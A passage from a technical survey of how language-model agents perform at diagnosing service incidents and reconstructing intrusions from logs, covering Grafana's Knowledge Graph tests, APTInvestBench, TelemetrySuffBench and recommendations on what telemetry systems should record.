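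2. The index no longer fitted in memory. The servers holding it hit their 8 GB limit, crashed and restarted about every 48 minutes.
3. Lookups slowed down, so the programs that carry out searches had to wait.
4. Users noticed slow searches, and an alert fired.

The oversized index also made the customer's own searches slow and resource-intensive. When the alert fired, the large number of these heavy queries was the most noticeable thing in the monitoring data, and it looked like a good explanation for the busy servers and slow searches.

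The company gave Claude Opus 4.8 the alert and let it query the production data. In half of the runs, it could also use Grafana's Knowledge Graph, an automatically generated map of a customer's services, machines and databases that shows their dependencies and health. A person had checked the true cause, and two other models graded the answers without being told which set-up had produced them. The company repeated the experiment with a second incident, in which a slow backend caused the service in front of it to run out of memory.

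| Incident | Steps from alert to cause | Correct with Knowledge Graph | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized index | 3 | 15 of 16 runs | 1 of 16 runs |
| Slow backend | 1 | 8 of 16 runs | 7 of 16 runs |

In 10 of the 16 index runs without the graph, the agent blamed the query storm and concluded that the system was recovering on its own. The storm was real, so the agent chose the wrong cause but did not invent one. Checking each claim against $E$ might not have caught this error, because the agent could have cited real heavy queries and busy servers. That evidence was insufficient because it did not show why the queries had become heavy. The restarts may also explain the supposed recovery, since a server that has just restarted looks healthy until its memory fills up again.

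Grafana Labs argues that a model is more likely to be wrong the further the cause is from the alert. The two incidents fit this claim but cannot establish it, because they also differ in other ways. The first had a conspicuous decoy, while solving the second depended on a single log line that named the slow backend. A test of the claim would vary the distance and keep the rest of the incident the same.

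The graph's effect on the index incident is too large to be due to chance. But the 32 runs cover only that incident, which Grafana Labs chose because it should suit the graph, so they don't show how an agent behaves on incidents in general. The second incident tested whether the graph would mislead the agent when the answer was not in it. Grafana Labs takes the similar scores as a sign that the graph is safe to leave on, but with 16 runs per set-up, even a 20-point drop in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed. The company also benefits if customers leave the graph on. According to its *Knowledge graph pricing*, the graph comes with paid products and typically adds 5% to 10% to the metrics a customer stores, which the company bills as usage.

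### Different answers to the same question

Sixteen identical runs of the index investigation received four different grades, from correct to confidently wrong. Each run took 13 to 31 queries and cost $0.56 to $1.26. Some of the spread in grades may come from the judge model, which Grafana Labs found also varied from run to run.

Such variation would remain even if the operator turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had agents attempt 500 programming tasks ten times in each of 12 configurations. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run of the same configuration, and the variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting that should remove the randomness. The hardware's calculations still differ slightly from run to run, and one different word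 early on can change the steps the agent takes afterwards.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern in office tasks such as scheduling meetings. Six models carried out each of 19 tasks ten times. When two runs differed, they first diverged within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan did not test diagnoses, but the first query in a diagnosis often reflects the first hypothesis, so an early difference could easily affect the conclusion.

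Bjarnason and colleagues use two measures to describe how much depends on luck. For an incident that an agent diagnosed correctly in $c$ of $m$ runs, they are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

The pass@$k$ metric estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ runs is correct, and pass^$k$ estimates the chance that all of them are. In Grafana's slow-backend incident, the agent without the graph was correct in 7 of 16 runs, which gives a pass@3 of 85% and a pass^3 of about 6%. An engineer who starts three investigations will probably get the right answer at least once, but will usually also get a wrong one and have to tell them apart.

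*Introducing o11y-bench* (Grafana Labs, 2026) presents a benchmark of 63 monitoring tasks and reports that many models solved a task at least once in three attempts but far fewer did so consistently. It ranks the models by a score that is also called Pass^3 but is the average over three runs. An agent that solves a task once in three attempts would get 33% on this score and 0% on the measure above.

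Taking the most common answer to deal with the variation would have failed on the index incident, where 10 of the 16 runs without the graph blamed the query storm. The runs all saw the same misleading data, so their agreement added little evidence.

### Supplying the evidence in advance

Some teams try to make investigations more reliable by narrowing the search. In an account published by CNCF (2026), the foundation behind the container management software Kubernetes, a team compares investigations of the same alert by the same model. The agent pursued three different hypotheses and took more than 20 steps without a runbook, a written guide to handling a type of alert, but took 12 steps when it had one.

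Coroot, another monitoring company, goes further and gives the model no tools to search the data. Its software correlates the data and gives the model a list of findings. In *The hard part of AI root cause analysis*, Sivko (2026) tested 11 models on one such list, with one attempt each. The fault was a network delay between a catalogue service and its database, which Sivko had introduced as an experiment with a fault-injection tool. To pass, a model had to name the experiment, explain how the delay led to errors on the website, and recommend deleting both the experiment and the schedule that would restart it.

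The list could mislead a model because Postgres, the database, times a query until it has sent the last byte of the answer, so a slow network makes the database itself look slow. Qwen3 Coder Next blamed the database and suggested giving it more capacity, even though the list included the experiment. This is the same kind of mistake as blaming Grafana's query storm, but here the prompt already contained the evidence against it.

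Five models passed, and four found the cause but gave an incomplete fix or formatted the answer badly. Sivko counts the other two as missing the cause, but according to his notes, one of them, Qwen3.6, found the experiment and only got the name of the resource to delete wrong. Ten of the 11 models therefore identified the cause.

Sivko concludes that the reasoning in root cause analysis "is basically solved" and that preparing the data is now the hard part. He concedes that one incident is not a benchmark. This incident was also fairly easy to diagnose, because the list included an event that named the experiment and showed that it had started just as the errors began. Accidental failures rarely leave such a clear record. Coroot benefits from Sivko's conclusion because it sells software that prepares the data. Coroot's *Compare Editions* lists AI root cause analysis only under the paid edition.

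ClickHouse, whose database many companies use to store monitoring data, reached a less optimistic conclusion in 2025. Its *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?* describes a test of five models on four datasets, each with one anomaly, created using a demonstration application. InfoQ (2025) reports that GPT-5 did no better than the other models and that ClickHouse judged autonomous diagnosis not yet ready. Four anomalies are also too few for a general conclusion, and the models are older than most of those in Coroot's test.

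Traversal's 25% and Coroot's ten out of 11 could both be accurate. An agent in ORCA-bench has to find the relevant records among 50 GB of data, whereas Coroot's models received about 9,800 tokens that included the answer. Coroot's result is weak evidence about incidents that its software fails to anticipate. InfoQ's *AI Root Cause Analysis Shifts from Model Reasoning to Context Engineering* points out that an agent with tools can look for signals that a fixed pipeline would leave out. In Grafana's slow-backend incident, the graph did not contain the decisive log line, but the agent could still search for it and found the cause in half of its runs. A model that receives only a prepared list would have to recognize that something was missing and abstain.

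## Intrusion investigation with changing logs in APTInvestBench

After a break-in, a security team has to work out everything the intruder did, because any action the team misses may leave a way back in. The records are rarely complete, since some machines run no monitoring software, old logs expire, and intruders delete entries that would expose them. APTInvestBench, a benchmark from September 2026, tests how well language model agents investigate when the available logs change. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, a skilled attacker who stays in a network for a long time.

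APTInvestBench contains 56 intrusions reconstructed from published incident reports. A program called EvidenceForge generated logs for each intrusion, including records of ordinary activity, from a specification of the intruder's actions and the computers, users and addresses involved. The logs hold 16.4 million records, of which about one in 1,560 belongs to an attack. Each intrusion comes in up to seven versions with different logs, for a total of 370 cases.

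An agent starts with three unverified alerts, some of which may be false alarms. It searches the logs with a query tool and then writes a report. In the formal part, it lists the intruder's actions and cites the supporting records by identifier. Suspicions it cannot prove belong in a separate list of hypotheses. The instructions warn that a search with no results does not disprove an alert, since the record behind the alert may be missing from the version of the logs the agent is searching.

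The main comparison uses ten of the 56 intrusions, with 1.8 million records and 75 actions that count towards the score. Eleven models worked in the same agent framework, OpenAI's Codex. In a second comparison, one model, MiniMax-M3, worked in four frameworks.

### Why one record is often not enough

One of the intrusions follows a hacking group known as APT27 onto a Windows web server. There, the server's own worker program, w3wp.exe, creates a file called error2.aspx. Files of this type are web pages that the server runs as programs, so an intruder who plants one may be able to control the server by visiting the page. Establishing that w3wp.exe created the file takes two records:

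| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process creation | w3wp.exe started and received an identifier | Whether it created the file |
| File creation | A process with a certain identifier created error2.aspx | Which program that process was |

The identifiers match, so the two records together show that w3wp.exe created the file. APTInvestBench uses the term "witness" for a set of records that together are enough to establish one action. Showing that the page gave an intruder control of the server would take further evidence.

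Some witnesses depend on a pattern, such as a computer contacting an outside server at regular intervals. For this pattern, the benchmark requires at least three web requests spread over at least a minute, with the longest gap no more than twice the shortest. In one intrusion, three requests came 240 and 171 seconds apart, a ratio of 1.4, so they qualify. In another, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited three requests that do not qualify because their ratio is 4.1, an error that would not be caught by counting relevant citations. The agent's searches had also returned three requests that would have qualified.

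### Evidence that is available, acquired and cited

An action is recoverable if the logs in a given version still contain at least one witness for it. To locate where evidence gets lost, the developers count actions at four points:

- $N$ is the number of actions that count towards the score.
- $R$ is the number of recoverable actions.
- $O$ is the number for which the agent's queries returned a complete witness.
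- $K$ is the number for which the formal part of the report cites a complete witness.

An agent may cite only records that its queries returned, so $K \le O \le R \le N$. The share of actions that the report substantiates is therefore

$$\frac{K}{N} = \frac{R}{N} \times \frac{O}{R} \times \frac{K}{O},$$

because $R$ and $O$ cancel. The first ratio depends only on the logs. The second measures how well the agent searches them, and the third how much of the evidence it found ends up in the report. The equation holds when no denominator is zero and when the counts are totals over all cases. If someone instead averages each ratio over the cases, the averages usually no longer multiply to the right result.

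Suppose an intrusion has 20 actions and three investigations each substantiate six of them:

| Investigation | $N$ | $R$ | $O$ | $K$ | $R/N$ | $O/R$ | $K/O$ | $K/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 20 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 100% | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Poor report | 20 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40% | 30% |
| Poor logs | 20 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 40% | 100% | 75% | 30% |

The investigations in these rows have the same final share, but each needs a different remedy. Better logging would not help the first two, and a better agent could add at most two actions to the third.

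The benchmark's main score, citation coverage, is $K/R$. In the example, it is 30% for the first two investigations and 75% for the third. It does not penalise an agent for missing logs, so an agent can score high and still have a poor picture of the intrusion. When GPT-5.6 Sol investigated an intrusion called Spyder using network records alone, seven of the ten actions were recoverable. The agent found and cited witnesses for six, which is 86% of the recoverable actions but 60% of all actions. When its searches for alerts from individual computers returned nothing, it did not invent a chain of programs to fill the gap. It listed a possible data theft as a hypothesis.

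### Evidence found but left out of the report

Across the eleven models, the agents' queries returned a witness for 44.3% of recoverable actions, but the agents cited one in their reports for only 25.0%. Just under 82% of the intruders' actions were recoverable, so the agents substantiated about 20% of all the actions in their reports.

| Model | Witness acquired ($O/R$) | Share of those cited ($K/O$) | Citation coverage ($K/R$) |
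|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 23.5% | 4.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 64.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 71.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 60.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 63.8% | 48.2% |
| All eleven models | 44.3% | 56.4% | 25.0% |

Four older MiniMax models scored below 10% and pull the average down. But even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eleven, substantiated less than half of the recoverable actions. GPT-5.6 Sol found far more evidence than GPT-5.5 but cited a smaller share of what it found, so their final scores are almost the same.

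The low scores are not mainly due to the requirement for a complete witness. If a single relevant record were enough, GPT-5.5's coverage would rise from 41.4% to 50.7%, and the four older models would still be below 15%.

The agents continue investigating after they follow up the alerts. With full logs, the searches suggested by the three alerts return witnesses for 16.4% of recoverable actions, while MiniMax-M3 reached 59.0% in the same cases and GPT-6 Astra reached 80.3%. But the agents left out some of the evidence from these first searches. Over all versions of the logs, GPT-6 Astra failed to cite a witness for 22.5% of the actions that its suggested searches had supported. For MiniMax-M2, the suggested searches supported 14.4% of recoverable actions but the final reports supported only 4.3%, so it would have scored higher if it had stopped early and cited what it had.

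In one run, MiniMax-M3, working in the OpenCode framework, investigated the Spyder intrusion and searched for a suspicious web address. The search returned 22 records, including complete witnesses for five actions, among them the delivery of the first malicious program. The agent's report did not cite a sufficient set of records for any of the five. By the end of the run, the agent had acquired witnesses for six actions but cited a witness for only one.

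The eleven models acquired and cited evidence less often for actions that need two linked records than for those that need one. For one-record actions, they acquired the evidence in 60.1% of cases and cited it in 42.8%. For two-record actions, the figures were 28.1% and 11.6%. The two groups contain different actions, so the two-record ones may also be harder in other ways. For 80% of the actions that GPT-6 Astra had evidence for but failed to support, it cited none of the relevant records, so it was not usually just one record short.

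It is not clear why agents omit so much. The instructions may contribute, because they tell the agent to list only directly supported actions and warn that false positives can lose credit. A cautious agent may therefore leave out an action it could have proved. GPT-6 Astra did cite selectively, as none of its citations in the formal part pointed to records of ordinary background activity.

The gap also appears outside APTInvestBench. In *DiagChain*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) had six models reconstruct attacks in 69 cases and found that GPT-5.5 saw 84.5% of the relevant records on average but cited 61.9%. They also tested a possible remedy on 12 cases with GLM-5.2. With plain retrieval, the agent left 30.6% of the relevant evidence it had seen out of its final answer. With a fuller workflow, in which the agent kept a running draft of its reconstruction and checked that each step had evidence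 before submitting it, the figure fell to 5.4%, though the agent found slightly less evidence. The workflow changed several things at once, so the test doesn't show which helped, but it suggests that much of the loss is avoidable.

### What happens when log sources disappear

The seven versions of the logs imitate common gaps. Endpoint records come from the computers, network records from sensors that monitor the traffic between them, and perimeter records from the network's edge.

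| Version | What the agent can search | Recoverable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All records | 97.3% |
| Endpoint-only | Endpoint records | 85.3% |
| Network-only | Network records | 37.3% |
| Tiered retention | 8 hours of endpoint records, 6 of network and application records, 4 of perimeter records | 65.3% |
| Group sampling | All endpoint records, about half of the network and perimeter events | 94.7% |
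| Targeted suppression | All records except some that every witness for one chosen action needs | 85.3% |
| Matched benign removal | All records except an equal number of ordinary ones | 97.3% |

The percentages imply that 64 of the 75 actions have a witness in the endpoint records and 28 have one in the network records. Since 19 have one in both, the two sources together cover 73 actions, the same number that can be recovered with full logs. Every recoverable action can therefore be established from one of the two sources alone.

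Other attacks leave more scattered traces. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) staged seven attacks in which intruders hid malicious code in software that others install. They then used a program with fixed rules, not a language model, to reconstruct the attacks. It recovered 39.1% of the expected steps from the best single source and 48.1% from all sources together, and the gain depended more on which sources it combined than on how many. A separate manual check found traces of 37 of the 47 attack phases in the logs. Phases and steps are different units, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the program often failed to connect evidence that was in the logs. APTInvestBench establishes what is recoverable before any agent starts to search, so gaps in the logs can be told apart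 from failures by the agent.

To see what a missing source does to the agents, the developers compared their reports on the same intrusions with full and with endpoint-only logs. They counted only actions that were recoverable in both versions. There were 41 such actions, and with eleven models this makes 451 pairs of results:

| | Cited with endpoint-only logs | Not cited with endpoint-only logs | Total |
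|---|---|---|---|
| Cited with full logs | 80 | 44 | 124 |
| Not cited with full logs | 37 | 290 | 327 |
| Total | 117 | 334 | 451 |

Coverage fell from 124 of 451 results (27.5%) with full logs to 117 (25.9%) with changed logs. The agents lost support for 44 of the original 124 results (35.5%), but the net drop was only 1.6 percentage points because they gained support for 37 others. For a security team, the gains don't make up for the losses, because proof that the intruder copied files from one computer does not help the team find the back door on another.

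GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 10 of the 41 actions to 18, although it lost support for half of the original 10. MiniMax-M3's score fell from 19 to 9, with no new actions gained. Its coverage across the four frameworks also fell by 25 points with endpoint-only logs in the second comparison. The small average change among the eleven models therefore doesn't show that agents in general cope well without network records.

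The benchmark records what each query returned, so it can also show at which step support was lost. With endpoint-only logs, the agent did not acquire a complete witness in 32 of the 44 losses (72.7%), and it acquired one but failed to cite it in the other 12 (27.3%). The proportions vary with the type of gap. When old records had expired, the agent had acquired the evidence in 15 of 27 losses (55.6%).

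Some of these losses would probably have occurred with no change in the logs. The comparison uses one run per model for each version of an intrusion. Agents often reach different results in identical runs, as Grafana's repeated investigations showed. The developers did not measure this variation, but the version with only ordinary records removed gives a rough idea of it. In that version, the agents lost support for 21 of 81 results (26%), although the evidence for the attack was still available. A large part of the 35.5% could therefore be due to chance.

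The reasons for the losses differ, though. Agents failed to acquire the evidence again for five of the 81 results (6%) when only ordinary records were removed, and for 32 of 124 (26%) when network records were removed. This suggests that losing the network records did make their searches worse. The difference is only a rough estimate of the effect because the two comparisons cover partly different intrusions.

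### When the evidence itself stays the same

An action that remains recoverable may still be harder to prove if, for example, the full logs contain three witnesses for it and the endpoint-only logs just one. The developers therefore ran a stricter comparison using only actions whose relevant records and witnesses were identical in both versions. Of the 75 actions, 45 met this condition, and 32 of those had suitable runs from all eleven models.

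The results still changed with the available logs. MiniMax-M3 acquired witnesses for 20 of the 32 actions with full logs and for 13 with endpoint-only logs. All five GPT models acquired witnesses for more actions with endpoint-only logs. GPT-5.6 Terra's count rose from 21 to 22, but the number of actions for which it cited witnesses fell from 13 to nine. In the second comparison, which had 37 such actions, citation coverage fell in all four frameworks.

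One of these actions involves the file error2.aspx. In a simple framework called Ref-ReAct, the agent with full logs searched for records about the server and found both records of the witness before any network record appeared. With endpoint-only logs, the agent queried a log of web visits that was no longer available, and it never acquired the two records, although they were still there. A missing source can thus lead an agent away from surviving evidence. However, each version was run only once, so the two searches could also have differed by chance.

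### Limits of the test

All the logs are synthetic. They follow real incident reports, but a generator may produce tidier records than a real network, where clocks are out of sync and identifiers go missing. The different versions of an intrusion only remove records, so they don't test how models handle false records added by an intruder. There is also little independent material, because the ten intrusions come from nine groups of related incidents and the seven versions of an intrusion aren't independent of each other. When the developers resampled the incident groups, GPT-6 Astra's lead over MiniMax-M3 held up, but GPT-5.6 Sol's could have been due to the choice of incidents.

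An acquired witness means only that the query tool returned the identifiers of the right records. The model may not have understood those records, or even seen them in full, because the tool shortens some results. In a set of earlier runs, the developers checked the saved output for 38 actions that agents had acquired evidence for but not adequately cited. The output contained the complete witness for 25 of them, so a shortened preview cannot explain the inadequate citations in those cases. The developers could not confirm that the output contained the complete witness for the other 13.

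Citation coverage doesn't measure whether the report is correct either. The benchmark pools all the citations in the formal part, so an agent gets credit for a complete witness even if the text around it is wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent framework, reported network contact every ten minutes but cited two connections almost 75 minutes apart. Checking whether a claim follows from its citations is a separate task, which methods such as GSAR are designed to do.

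Agents also make the opposite error, including the evidence in the report but putting it in the wrong place. In one investigation with full logs, GPT-6 Astra acquired witnesses for all 13 actions but got credit for only ten. It missed credit for the creation of error2.aspx, for example, because it mentioned the process record only in a description of the program, outside the formal part of the report. Misplaced evidence explains little of the overall gap, at least for MiniMax-M3. Counting citations elsewhere in the report, except those attached to hypotheses, raised its coverage by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the framework.

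It is also hard to tell whether an agent that does not mention an action has abstained. The developers reviewed 28 reports written after they had removed the evidence for one chosen action, and 21 did not mention it. Of 28 matching reports written with the evidence still there, 18 did not mention it either. Most of the omissions therefore probably have nothing to do with the missing evidence. To show that it abstained, an agent would have to say that it lacks evidence, and the report format has a field for such gaps.

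## Records that fit two causes in TelemetrySuffBench

Judging whether an agent was right to abstain requires knowing whether the evidence left the cause open. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) therefore includes pairs of failed runs that first go wrong at different components. When the benchmark hides certain fields, the records of the two runs become byte-for-byte identical.

The records come from agent workflows, not cloud services. Each workflow is a chain of components such as planning, memory, retrieval and tool calls. A model reads the trace of a finished run and has to identify where the fault began. It gets the whole trace at once, so its errors cannot result from a poor search.

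The argument about identical records applies to any kind of monitoring data. The underlying problem also occurs in cloud systems, where a component can pass on a fault without showing any sign of trouble. The benchmark's percentages and ranking of fields are less likely to apply to cloud systems, because a cloud fault such as a full disk doesn't usually begin with a choice that a program recorded.

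### Two faults with the same symptom

Each workflow has to update one record, such as a customer's order, and then check the result. The components pass along a short reference to the order, and a registry maps references to orders. In a faulty run, one component chooses a valid reference to the wrong order, but nothing fails at that point. Some steps later, a resolver looks up the reference and opens the wrong order, the update succeeds, and the final check reports a mismatch.

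The August 2026 benchmark contains 96 clean runs and 108 pairs of faulty runs. The runs in a pair share the task, the sequence of components and the symptom, and differ only in which component introduced the wrong reference. Each of nine components is the origin of 24 faults. A simplified pair might look like this:

| Part of the record | Fault starts in planning | Fault starts in retrieval | Either run with decisions hidden |
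|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | main = order A, latest = order B | main = order A, latest = order B | main = order A, latest = order B |
| Planning chooses | latest | main | redacted |
| Retrieval chooses | latest | latest | redacted |
| Resolver opens | order B | order B | order B |
| Final check | Expected A, found B | Expected A, found B | Expected A, found B |

Zhu and Pu call the chosen references decision content. All other fields are the same in both runs, so the runs become indistinguishable once the benchmark replaces the references with a "redacted" marker. Zhu and Pu confirmed this for all 108 pairs.

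Let $P_m(\tau)$ be everything the model sees of run $\tau$ when the benchmark shows only the fields in $m$, and let $\omega$ be the true origin. A pair is ambiguous if $P_m(\tau_a) = P_m(\tau_b)$ but $\omega_a \neq \omega_b$. For any fixed rule $f$ that names one origin,

$$f(P_m(\tau_a)) = f(P_m(\tau_b)) = \hat{\omega},$$

$$\omega_a \neq \omega_b \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{\omega} \text{ equals at most one of } \omega_a, \omega_b.$$

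The rule is therefore correct for at most one run in the pair. Random guessing doesn't raise this limit. If a model outputs $\omega_a$ with probability $p$ and $\omega_b$ with probability $q$, its expected accuracy over the pair is $(p+q)/2$, which is at most one half.

A cause is identifiable if different causes would have left different records. The cause in an ambiguous pair is not identifiable, even though every visible field is accurate and no two fields contradict each other. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* makes a similar complaint about some of OpenRCA's labels, but that complaint depends on someone's reading of each case. In TelemetrySuffBench, the ambiguity follows from how the pairs were made.

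### Detecting a fault without locating it

The researchers showed five models six versions of the same 312 runs. The table gives the range across the models. Detection F1 combines the share of reported faults that are real with the share of real faults that the model reports. Origin-step accuracy is the share of faulty runs for which the model identifies the exact event that introduced the fault.

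| Version | What it keeps | Detection F1 | Origin-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All fields except the answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | Event types, status, tool names and arguments, links between events | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| OpenTelemetry- and OpenInference-compatible | Fields that map directly onto two recording standards | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structural | Event types, status, links between events | 82.7–100% | 0% |
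| Content-redacted | As structural, with all content replaced by a marker | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |

When given full records, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 located 97.2% of the faults, GPT-5.5 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max 33.8%. When given the metadata and the two compatible versions, the models still recognised almost every failure but hardly ever found its origin. About 98% to 99% of their answers named the symptom, the update to the wrong record.

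Detection is easy in this benchmark because the final check reports the failure. A model that called every run faulty would have an F1 of 81.8%. The lowest score with structural records is barely above that, and the lowest with redacted content is below it. The two compatible versions contain the same fields, so they are one test of a reduced record, not independent tests of two standards.

### The fields that identify the origin

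For a finer comparison, Zhu and Pu sorted the fields into seven kinds and hid one kind at a time. They used 144 of the faulty runs. With full records, the models' accuracy on these runs ranged from 40.3% to 100%.

| Hidden fields | Example | Origin-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision content | The reference a component chose | 0% |
| Provenance | The registry of references | 9.0–66.0% |
| Verifier evidence | The expected and the actual record | 39.6–99.3% |
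| Terminal status | The failure of the final check | 41.0–100% |
| Propagation | Links from one event to the next | 56.2–100% |
| Tool and state data | Inputs and results of tool calls | 81.2–100% |

The seventh kind is identity, such as the name and type of each component. With only decision content, provenance and verifier evidence, accuracy was between 5.6% and 61.8%. Adding identity raised accuracy to between 86.1% and 100%.

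These four kinds are enough because they supply each step of the diagnosis. In the simplified pair, the reader needs the reference "latest", the registry entry that ties it to order B, the fact that the task required order A, and the name of the component that chose the reference. Tool results and the final status describe what happened afterwards. Every model had an accuracy of zero when given only tool and state data, verifier evidence and terminal status.

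Hiding decision content also reduced accuracy to zero. The identical records limit accuracy to 50%, and the rest of the drop came from the models' answers. In 98.1% of cases, they gave the step at which the resolver first used the reference, but no fault in the benchmark begins at that step.

Qwen 3.7 Max located more faults when it was given fewer fields. It located 40.3% with all fields visible, at least 81.2% without tool and state data, and at least 86.1% with only the four useful kinds of data. The additional fields removed no evidence, so they must have distracted the model.

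### Limits of a single fault generator

Zhu and Pu's generator puts every fault into decision content, so the importance of that content is partly built in. The researchers repeated the tests on 216 new runs and got much the same pattern, but those runs came from the same generator.

TelemetrySuffBench also tests a second kind of fault, in which a component accepts evidence that it should have reconciled first. GPT-5.6 Sol located 92% of 25 such faults when it had full records, and none when the decision content was removed. This supports the main result, but the test is small and uses one model, and the fault is again a bad decision.

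Natural failures, which nobody injected, are much harder to locate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 natural failures of three agent systems and had experts label the decisive step in each. On 218 of them, the five models Zhu and Pu tested found that step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with full records and in none with the content redacted. Content therefore matters outside the generator too, but the 97.2% does not indicate how well a model would do on natural failures. Some of the difference may come from the labels, because the experts' first, independent choices of step agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

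Status fields never identified the origin in TelemetrySuffBench, but they are very useful for some other faults. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten kinds of operational fault into five agent systems. The best model named the right kind of fault in 24.8% of cases and the right component in 31%. When a tool failed outright, however, the step where the fault began carried an error status, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed the right kind of fault among its top three in 24 of 25 cases.

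Even detection can fail with a different generator. In one of the ten faults, a safety check lets through a request it should block. The forged approval looks exactly like a real one to a reader who doesn't know the policy, and the models usually reported no fault.

### Abstaining when two origins fit

In a separate test, Zhu and Pu told the models to abstain if the evidence did not support a single origin. They used 72 pairs, each in two answerable and two ambiguous versions. The sparse ambiguous version shows as few fields as possible, and the rich one shows as many as possible while keeping the two runs identical, so it hides only decision content.

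No model named an origin for a sparse record. For rich records, the results ranged from 12.5% to 100%. An answer counted as unsupported even if it happened to match the label, since the model had the same evidence for the other run. The researchers then tried three other instructions, and the most effective one told the model to eliminate alternative origins before answering. The table compares it with the plain rule on the rich versions:

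| Model | Unsupported answers, plain rule | Unsupported answers, elimination | Needless abstention, plain rule | Needless abstention, elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Unsupported answers fell by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points in three models, while the other two still answered every ambiguous case. Claude Opus 5 declined to answer few of the records that did identify the origin, but GPT-5.6 Sol declined a third of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of correct responses over all versions, counting both correct origins and justified abstentions, rose only from 74.7% to 75.7%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 74.1% to 86.1%.

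DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max never abstained needlessly, but their share of correct responses fell with the elimination instruction, from 38.0% to 25.9% and from 38.9% to 26.6% respectively. Half of the records were answerable, so with the instruction each model found the right origin for at most slightly more than half of those. On the new runs, the instruction did reduce DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unsupported answers, so its result in the table may not be typical.

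An explicit rule seems to matter a lot for some models. The answer format in the earlier test of fields also let models abstain, but almost every answer named the resolver step. Even if all the exceptions came from Claude Opus 5, it must have answered at least 90% of the records without decision content. With the rule spelled out, Claude Opus 5 answered 12.5% of records that hid the same fields.

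Models might also abstain for the wrong reason. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) warns that fact-checking systems can solve easy "not enough information" questions by noticing that evidence is absent or off-topic. Questions with relevant but incomplete evidence are harder because a system may mistake relevance for support. This shortcut would explain why all the models did well on sparse records. It could also affect the results for rich records, where the answerable version hides tool and state data and the ambiguous one hides decision content. A model could notice which fields were redacted without working out whether two origins fit. To rule this out, a test would need records that hide decision content but still leave only one possible origin.

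Models differ in the same way on cloud failures. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that one model, Luna, declared the cause undetermined in 42 of 89 cases, mostly where the data had few traces or none, while another, Haiku, answered 85 of 90. Luna's undetermined verdicts may well be justified, but without matched pairs nobody can tell how many of the 42 cases were undecidable.

### What systems should record

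A system that records only status, timing and the order of events will show that an agent workflow failed, but often not where the failure began. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for recording calls to language models, advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and makes tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents optional. These defaults are sensible because such content is bulky and may contain personal data. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, with a reference in the trace.

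An operator may not need all of this text. A short entry for each decision would hold the four useful kinds of field in TelemetrySuffBench: the component, the reference it chose, the registry entry in force at the time, and the expected and actual result. For natural failures, Chen and colleagues recommend recording the full context of each model call. In their tests, a diagnosing agent found the decisive step in about 30% of cases when it had complete traces and in 17% when it lacked the inputs and the description of the system.

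In the online shop, the equivalent of decision content would be a field that marks each order lookup as a first attempt or a retry. With enough of these marks from the first minutes, an engineer could see whether retries were piling up before the database became overloaded. The record should also show where data is missing. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) calls for explicit coverage information, so that an agent can distinguish a healthy component that produced no records from one that nobody was monitoring.

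If the deciding field is missing, an experiment can sometimes identify the cause instead. In the simplified pair, an engineer could restore the workflow to the moment before planning, force planning to choose the right reference and let the run continue. The update should then reach order A if the fault began in planning, but the run should fail as before if the fault began in retrieval. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about which part of an agent's history caused its behaviour need this kind of evidence, because one can't tell from a transcript alone whether something was a cause or merely occurred alongside it.

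The restored run has to match the original, which is hard to ensure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system with randomly failing tools and continued each from its saved copy. With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. The copies omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. When they saved that position too, all 24 matched. A production system has far more state to restore, including customers and outside companies, so an engineer there may have to add the missing field and wait for the failure to happen again.

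## Contradictory sources in AgentAbstain and in the theory of evidence

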